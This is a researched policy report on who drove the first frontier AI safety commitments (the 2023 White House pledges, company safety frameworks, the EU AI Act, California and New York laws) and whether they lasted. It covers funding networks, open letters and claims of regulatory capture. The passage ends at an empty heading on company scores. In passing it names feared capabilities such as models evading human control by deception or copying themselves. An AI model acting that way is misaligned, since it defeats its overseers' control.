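# Who drove the first frontier AI safety commitments, and did the commitments last?

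## What was promised, and how to tell whether a promise lasted

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises and rules that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The first were made in July 2023, when seven American companies gave the White House a list of pledges. By December 2025, companies had added their own safety policies, governments had held summits and issued declarations, a US president had signed an executive order, and the European Union, California and New York had passed laws. Some of these commitments are voluntary commitments, or pledges, which are public promises by a company or government that no AI-specific law requires it to keep. Others are mandates, which are duties imposed by a statute, regulation or binding executive order. This report covers how supporters got these commitments adopted and whether they lasted.

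### The window that ChatGPT opened

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Political scientists describe moments like the one that followed using terms from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon pictured three streams that run more or less separately: problems that compete for policymakers' attention, policy ideas developed by people in and around government, and politics, such as the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and someone can join the three streams.

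ChatGPT first made AI a more prominent policy problem, since any legislator could now try a capable model. Warnings from researchers followed. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts, the UN Secretary-General proposed steps towards global governance of AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first company pledges in Washington came after hearings in Congress and a White House meeting with chief executives.

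The window seems to have opened more for officials and experts than for voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports little strong evidence that the prominent warnings raised public interest in regulating AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined Swedish newspaper opinion pieces from the early 2010s onward and found, provisionally, that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. Neither finding is strong, and companies and governments did not negotiate the main pledges in Sweden. But if the pattern is general, few voters asked for the commitments that came later, so few were likely to defend them.

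Timing was another difficulty. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, points out that the policy window opened before most of the feared capabilities existed. Advocates were asking for rules that would create paperwork immediately for the sake of later benefits.

### What "frontier AI" means

Researchers had already written of models "at the frontier", but a white paper of 6 July 2023 brought the term into policy as a category for regulators. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Examples of these capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The paper's 24 authors came from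 universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The category was awkward because somebody has to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the rules cover it. The authors conceded that their definition was too imprecise for law, and some of them preferred to define the frontier as development aimed at new and broad capabilities, regardless of the danger.

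Governments mostly decided which models counted by comparing them with other models. The British government's definition, which Schuett and colleagues adopt, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) set a higher bar. Where a pledge mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that those pledges therefore did not cover GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or anything weaker.

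"Frontier AI" now usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* points out that, under this definition, a model can drop out of the category because a rival has overtaken it, without becoming any safer. It also observes that industry had settled on the word "frontier", so people who use it may sound friendlier to industry than they are. Comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) showed that readers still struggled to tell "frontier AI" from "foundation model" and "artificial general intelligence".

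### Compute thresholds

Companies need to know before they start training a model whether a rule will apply to it. Legislators have therefore often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

Engineers estimate the total with a simple product:

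training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but not the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 order and California's 2025 law.

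An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 100,000 of them would reach the lower figure, 10^25 operations, in about three days and the higher one, 10^26, in about a month.

Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10^26 as an example in an appendix, along with its merits and faults. The number is simple and objective, developers can calculate it in advance, and anyone who can pay for that much computation can probably pay for compliance too. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation each year, so a fixed threshold exempts steadily more capable models. A developer could also release a model just below the threshold for someone else to train past it. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by formula and placing light duties on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude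 below it.

The threshold can vary by type of model. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the Biden order set a lower reporting threshold for models that work mainly on biological sequence data.

### The main commitments, July 2023 to December 2025

Several entries below are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Some frameworks also include a pause promise, which commits the company to stop training or releasing models if those safeguards are not ready.

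| Date | Commitment | Makers | Legal force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with the Biden administration; nine more companies by July 2024 | Voluntary | Eight pledges, including internal and external testing, protection of unreleased models and public reports |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Voluntary | Safety framework with capability thresholds and a pause promise |
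| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Binding order | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and their safety test results, to the government |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Voluntary | Shared statement of frontier AI risks and a promise to cooperate on them |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Voluntary | Safety framework that ties risk levels to release and further development |
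| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Voluntary | Safety framework with regular tests for "critical capability levels" |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies, with the British and South Korean governments | Voluntary | Each company publishes a safety framework and says which risks it would find intolerable |
| May 2024 | AI Act (duties for general-purpose models from August 2025) | European Parliament and member states | Statute | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations, test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
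| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission convened | Voluntary means of complying with the AI Act | Detailed measures on transparency, copyright and safety |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | California legislature and governor | State statute | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York legislature and governor | State statute | Large developers publish safety protocols and report incidents |

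The entries are connected. When Apple signed the 2023 pledges a year late, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the executive order as building on those pledges. Governments also created bodies alongside the promises, above all AI safety institutes, which test frontier models and study their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023.

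### Persuasion or bargaining

Persuasion is one explanation for all this activity. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs use their time, money and reputation to get a proposal adopted when an opening appears, and they usually have the proposal ready beforehand. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on later research to distinguish visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and campaigners, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. In a related role, institutional entrepreneurs build a new body, standard or practice and get others to accept it. A company's first safety framework would be an example if rivals copied it.

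In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, Haas (1992) explained why officials would listen to experts. Haas described epistemic communities, networks of experts whose shared beliefs and claims to knowledge shape policy. Members hold the same values, agree on what causes the problem, accept the same standards of evidence and pursue a common policy project. Uncertainty lets them influence policy, because officials who cannot judge a technical problem ask specialists to interpret it. That influence becomes lasting when the specialists gain positions inside the administration.

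AI in 2023 fits that starting condition well, and *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies Haas's label to the AI safety movement. The label fits imperfectly because the movement's members work in the technology industry as well as in universities and policy organisations, so some of the experts advising on the rules worked for companies that would have to obey them.

Haas argued that how far governments follow experts still depends on who holds power. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China, Kalish (2025) similarly concludes that the AI safety movement acquired many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition limited what it could achieve.

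The rival explanation is bargaining. Officials want an agreement they can announce, companies want a good name and rules they can live with, and legislators want enough votes. Each gives something up, and the final wording reflects those concessions. Experts may supply the language, but the parties can agree to it without believing the experts. If all the concessions favor the companies, the result is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Anderljung and colleagues listed this among the risks of their own proposals, because regulators would depend on expertise held largely by the companies.

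Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the two.

The first thing to check is a provision's drafting history. If outside experts wrote the provision before any official or company wanted it, and it reached the final text nearly intact, that suggests persuasion. Wording that first appears in a company's comments on a draft suggests bargaining. A resemblance alone proves little. The 10^26 figure in the July 2023 white paper reappeared in the October order, but we can't tell from the match how it got there, or whether anybody made a concession elsewhere to get it included.

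The topics the parties dropped are often more telling. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed that the July 2023 pledges did not cover how a company should decide whether to let the public download a model. Meta had allowed this for some of its most advanced models, but most of the other signatories were reluctant to. If the pledges came from bargaining, we would expect them to omit a point on which the signatories disagreed. Yet the same pledges included testing whether models could help build weapons or copy themselves. Safety researchers had long worried about both, so this looks more like the result of persuasion.

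Who gained is also evidence. Lighter duties for the signatories, or heavier ones for their competitors, would suggest a deal. But it is easy to read too much into this, because a company can benefit from a rule that someone else argued for honestly. Leicht recalls that opponents called testing requirements regulatory capture when the requirements matched the leading developers' own safety plans.

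Haas's method was to compare policymakers' beliefs over time, and to compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, provides part of the first comparison for Britain, where a sense of crisis and talk of a threat to humanity came before a change in the government's approach. This order of events is some evidence that persuasion explains at least the change in approach.

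*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) extends Kingdon's term "entrepreneur" to the largest technology firms. These firms both argue and trade, so calling them entrepreneurs doesn't establish which explanation is right. The explanations differ on whether the other side changed its mind or received something in return, and often it will have done some of each.

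### Four tests of durability

"Did it last?" is really four questions, and they can have different answers.

1. Text: do the words still stand, or has somebody weakened, replaced or repealed them?
2. Practice: do the people bound by the commitment do what it says?
3. Cost: do they still do it when it means a delayed product, lost revenue or a political fight?
4. Succession: does it outlive the officials, executives or governing party that sponsored it?

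Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, promises in 2024 to give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release. It keeps the promise for two models. Then a competitor announces a launch, and Larkfield gives the testers only four days with its third model, which it calls an "update". The promise is still on its website, unchanged, so anyone who checked only the wording would record a success, even though Larkfield broke the promise under competitive pressure. Now suppose a new chief executive deletes the page, but the company's engineers go back to thirty days because a large customer insists on it. The practice has then outlasted both the written promise and the person who sponsored it.

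A vaguely worded commitment can easily pass the test of whether its text has stayed the same. Schuett and colleagues contrast high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules that name a testing procedure. Rules go out of date and need rewriting, while a principle can stay unchanged for years even as conduct changes. An amendment therefore doesn't always weaken a commitment, and a commitment that was never amended may simply have required little from the start.

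Some pledges also include an end condition. The July 2023 signatories intended theirs to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Quietly abandoning the pledge would therefore break it only if no such regulations were in force.

Practice is the hardest test to apply, because outsiders often cannot see what companies do. On the day of the White House announcement, the Associated Press reported that the pledges called for some third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, carried by PBS, 2023). Where no one can check whether a promise was kept, the right entry is "unknown". A commitment that has never been expensive to keep has not yet faced the cost test.

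Existing scholarship comes close to applying these tests. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six governance arrangements from "strong" to "failing" and gave voluntary company commitments the lowest mark for both accountability and resilience under stress. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are his alone. They mainly measure how well an arrangement equips outsiders to correct a company. That doesn't show whether a commitment lasted, because a company may keep a promise that nobody can enforce, and a government may not enforce a law even when it can.

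## The people, money and ideas behind the first pledges

AI companies were making public promises about safety years before the White House asked for any. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit meant to work out good practice with researchers and civil society groups. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from advanced technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants endorsed 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate so that they would not skimp on safety in a race with each other. These promises were so general that a company could hardly break them, but OpenAI made a much more specific one in 2018.

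### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, set out its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

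A company that kept this promise would give up its main business just as that business became most valuable. But the charter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to building AGI, so in practice OpenAI decides.

The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bound its new for-profit corporation to publish the charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. The duty to publish the charter does not clearly require the corporation to follow the clause. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

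Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, listed five principles for the company in *Our principles*, but did not include the charter's clause on stopping to assist a rival. He did, however, expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) compared this document with the charter for the broadcaster Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, under a heading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The omission doesn't establish that, since the charter still stands. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe any preparations for acting on it.

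OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for a market in which many AI companies can succeed under shared safety standards. Unlike the charter's promise, this remedy for racing doesn't require any company to drop out. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the charter's condition, so the promise has kept its wording for eight years without requiring OpenAI to act on it or give anything up.

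### The AI safety community

The worry behind that clause came from a community older than the companies. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the community to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first aimed to hasten AGI, but turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligent machine might cause enormous harm, perhaps even human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the concern to a wider public.

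The community reached industry well before it reached governments. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his institute's lead donor, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

From about 2015 a more optimistic group gained influence, led by the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. They expected AI to improve gradually, thought the technical problems could be solved, and wanted to work closely with the leading companies. Amodei and Christiano each led safety research at OpenAI. Amodei left to start Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which incubated a model-testing group. Staff from that group later helped design the first company safety frameworks. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023, according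 to Campos and Schiff, it had granted $330 million to the field. Many people in this circle belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined four ways its members form and spread beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. The same set of ideas guides the student's reading, choice of career and research.

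Campos and Schiff explain that the community needed its own institutions because there were no degree courses in AI safety and few established credentials. Funders therefore paid for online courses, forums where people could share research without peer review, and training programmes that paired newcomers with mentors. This produced a workforce quickly, but it also tended to produce people who agreed with one another, and critics have called the field a near-monoculture.

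The evidence on recruitment and belief is good, but it doesn't extend far into government. Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community developed and maintained itself, and they deliberately didn't study parallel groups in depth. The most important of these is AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Without a comparison of the two groups, readers can't tell from the study why officials in 2023 listened to one more than the other.

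Campos and Schiff report that the AI safety community worked mostly on technical research until ChatGPT appeared, and that funders then rapidly increased their grants for policy. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that money for governance work came ahead of publications about it. This suggests that funders were paying for people and organisations before there was much governance research, and that the community mainly had staff to offer when the chance to influence policy came.

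### Grants and placements in Washington

Politico described in October 2023 how those staff had reached the American government. The main grants from Open Philanthropy that appear in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* are these:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | 2019 and 2021 | $55 million and $42 million | Almost all of the centre's funding |
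| Horizon fellowship | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows in government and think tanks |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Organised the May 2023 statement on extinction |
| RAND, a large policy research organisation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small non-profit that was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow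 who came directly from OpenAI. American law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other organisations also do so.

Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that it grew because Congress had very few staff who understood the technology. This resembles the uncertainty that, according to Haas, gives experts an opportunity to influence policy.

The clearest example of someone with a proposal ready comes from RAND, whose staff later contributed to the October 2023 executive order. In April, the month of the first RAND grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public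 internet. A RAND spokesman told Politico that the document was unfinished and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

The network behaved much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. But despite its access to congressional staff, it did not get the boldest measure its members asked for, a requirement that developers hold a licence. None of the main commitments adopted by the end of 2025 included one.

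Ethics specialists objected to the fellowship arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns.

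Politico reported, however, that a document Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also endorsed ideological diversity and said candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's description of the programme no longer included the language about shared interests.

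The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) revealed an earlier placement, based on records the newspaper had obtained under freedom of information law. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on cybersecurity and AI, to help shape the administration's AI policy. Buchanan later worked on the White House pledges. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, rather than a donor, ultimately paid him.

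Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny, who now heads it, but printed none.

The Examiner's central claim was that this hiring led to policies that Anthropic supported. Its main example was restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Buchanan helped design and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep in 2025. But the first of these controls dated from October 2022, and Anthropic's support more than two years later is weak evidence that the company or its investors had asked for them. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

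The two news organisations established that Open Philanthropy decided which think tanks would grow and helped pay for staff whom short-handed offices were glad to have. Neither produced evidence that it directed policy, such as an instruction or a grant that depended on the recipient taking a position. Funding of this kind still changes the advice officials hear, even if nobody tells an adviser what to think, because it selects people for what they already believe. That influence is a legitimate subject for disclosure rules.

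It is much harder to establish how much difference the selection made. Campos and Schiff describe a similar, long dispute within the community over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Some members thought the grant had sped up dangerous research. Others replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The two sides never settled this, although they knew the grant's amount, date and recipient. Researchers have far less evidence for measuring a fellow's effect on a Senate bill.

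### The open letters of 2023

The network's most public efforts were two letters. In the first, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The signatories included Elon Musk, who had given the institute $10 million in its early days, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In May the Center for AI Safety published the second, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Campos and Schiff, its signatories included the chief executives of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors.

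The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, but none of them had signed the call for a pause. A pause would have delayed their companies' work by months. The statement committed signers to nothing specific, so people with very different interests could easily sign it. Musk had signed the call for a pause, but he still announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

Officials responded to the letters, but no government adopted the proposed pause. In April 2023 a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, promised rules for very powerful AI and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a summit. In September von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her annual address to the Parliament.

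These citations are the most direct evidence of persuasion in this period, but they don't show that the letters changed anyone's plans. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the first letter. The White House had called in company executives in early May, before the statement appeared. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which describes a fear he already had. The letters seem to have made it respectable for officials to talk about extreme risks, and given those who already wanted to act famous signatories to cite.

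### How much the companies shaped the agenda

On a rival account, companies shaped the agenda and the warnings served their interests. Open Philanthropy did have ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, a senior Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, while running RAND. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns on his investment would go to philanthropy. According to the Examiner, he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

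These ties would matter most in the argument over licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would instead burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while smaller developers with less dangerous systems would escape. Both effects are possible, because a fixed cost that falls only on the leading companies can also make it harder for others to join them.

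The companies disagreed about licensing, however. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". If people close to Anthropic were promoting licences for the company's benefit, they were promoting a policy that one of its co-founders opposed.

Technology companies also had their own means of influence. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five companies, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon, together put almost $69 million into federal lobbying in 2022. That figure covers lobbying on all subjects, so it cannot be compared directly with grants for AI safety. Still, it makes it hard to believe that a few fellowships gave the network more influence than industry.

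*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to document corporate influence. It lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, from lobbying and political donations to hyping products and complaining of unfair treatment. The team, led by Trinity College Dublin and including researchers from Edinburgh, Carnegie Mellon and Delft, then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

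The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a set of 100 news stories they had been sharing in a private forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters stories, picked out 181 by title and drew their sample from those. Two researchers coded each article separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories. The most common justification the articles reported was that regulation stifles innovation.

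The results varied greatly with how the team found the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and companies, the figures were 24% and 5%. The two coders also often disagreed before they discussed their answers, marking exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and having no mechanism in common in 35.

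The count is also hard to use as a measure of power because of how it defines the mechanisms of capture. One is a government repeating industry's framing, which an official might do out of honest agreement. Another is lobbying, which counts whether or not it works. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and does not try to measure the extent or causes of capture. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers says the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

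The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about the first pledges, because its Reuters sample begins in October 2023, three months after the companies made them. The arguments it found most often are also arguments against regulation. They show companies resisting rules, which is different from using fear of extinction to get rules that suited them. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each around the British and Korean summits and about three around the French one in early 2025, but a sample of one news agency over three short periods is only weak evidence of a change over time.

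The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes a similar shift. In 2023 companies told legislators they were worried about safety and wanted regulation. Altman called regulation "essential" in testimony to Congress, and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a safety bill in California. AI Now takes this as proof that the earlier support was superficial. It is at least good evidence that companies found it easy to support regulation in general and became less agreeable when a legislature proposed a specific duty.

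### Extinction risk and present harms

AI Now also argues that fear of future catastrophe often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, and from existing laws that could have held them to account. It adds that the safety agenda tied governments more closely to industry, because most of the resulting work was voluntary and companies helped set the testing standards.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Politico a reason to expect such displacement. He said that Congress has little time for technology and that people in Washington feel they will get "one shot" before Congress moves on. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

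Both are plausible, and the dispute is about how scarce attention was. Critics could support their side by identifying a bill on discrimination or privacy that lost its sponsors to the extinction debate, or by measuring what legislators discussed before and after the spring of 2023, but the critics quoted here do neither. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during Britain's AI summit, called existential threats profound and then insisted on action against threats "currently causing harm". AI Now itself praises Biden's executive order as a bright spot for accountability in the government's own use of AI. Present harms were therefore still a concern in American policy, even if they had to compete for attention.

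Two years later, in November 2025, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks pointed to the same funding to make the opposite complaint. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by wealthy donors. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors and calls the movement top-down. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

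The two countries have such different politics and media that the gap between them cannot show what donors achieved in one of them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the subjects the donors funded. Open Philanthropy said that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

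Sacks's accusation mattered politically even though the evidence for it was weak. Senator Ted Cruz had already complained to federal agencies in 2024 that donor-funded fellows were shaping policy, and by April 2025 he was investigating an AI non-profit. The placements that gave the network access under Biden made its ideas easy to attack as a donor's project once Republicans held power.

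## The White House pledges of 2023 and their 2026 successor

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. According to the White House's summary, they discussed how much companies should disclose about their AI systems, how to check that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attack. Eleven weeks later those four companies and three others made eight pledges under the headings of safety, security and trust.

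### What the companies agreed to

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the White House's work on AI. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ben Buchanan, the adviser whom Matheny had hired, worked on it too. Pledges were the quickest thing they could get because only the companies had to agree. A law would have needed Congress, where no bill on frontier AI was close to passing.

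The companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI had recruited outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and in April it had begun paying people who reported security flaws in its products. On the day of the May meeting, several developers agreed to let the public attack their models at a hacker convention that August.

| | Commitment | What the companies promised |
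|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models before release, looking for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, autonomous control of other systems, and harm to society |
| 2 | Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| 3 | Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from outsiders and from disloyal staff |
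| 4 | Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws |
| 5 | Watermarking and provenance | Develop ways to show that AI produced a picture or recording |
| 6 | Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, what they are suitable for, and how they did in safety tests |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children |
| 8 | Society's greatest challenges | Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about it |

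Sixteen companies signed, in three groups:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI
- July 2024: Apple

The first two groups signed slightly different texts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version dropped the July condition that a model had to surpass everything then on the market, and instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The change made sense for newcomers such as IBM and Cohere, which might have released several models without beating GPT-4. Under the July wording, they would have promised almost nothing about those models.

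The three-page document sets no deadlines or penalties and does not arrange for anyone to check on the signatories. It does not address whether the public should be able to download models, probably because the companies disagreed about this. It also omits the licences and pauses that some safety advocates wanted, as well as copyright and the sources of training data, although authors and artists were already suing several AI companies over both.

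Most of the people with an interest in the list could find one of their own concerns on it. Besides the safety researchers' concerns about weapons and autonomy, it included bias and privacy, which the Biden administration had already taken up in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The eighth commitment is work that any company would be glad to advertise. Persuasion probably explains much of what got onto the list, but bargaining more likely explains why each item would be so little burden to the companies, since none of them would have to prove that they had carried it out.

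### How the 16 companies scored

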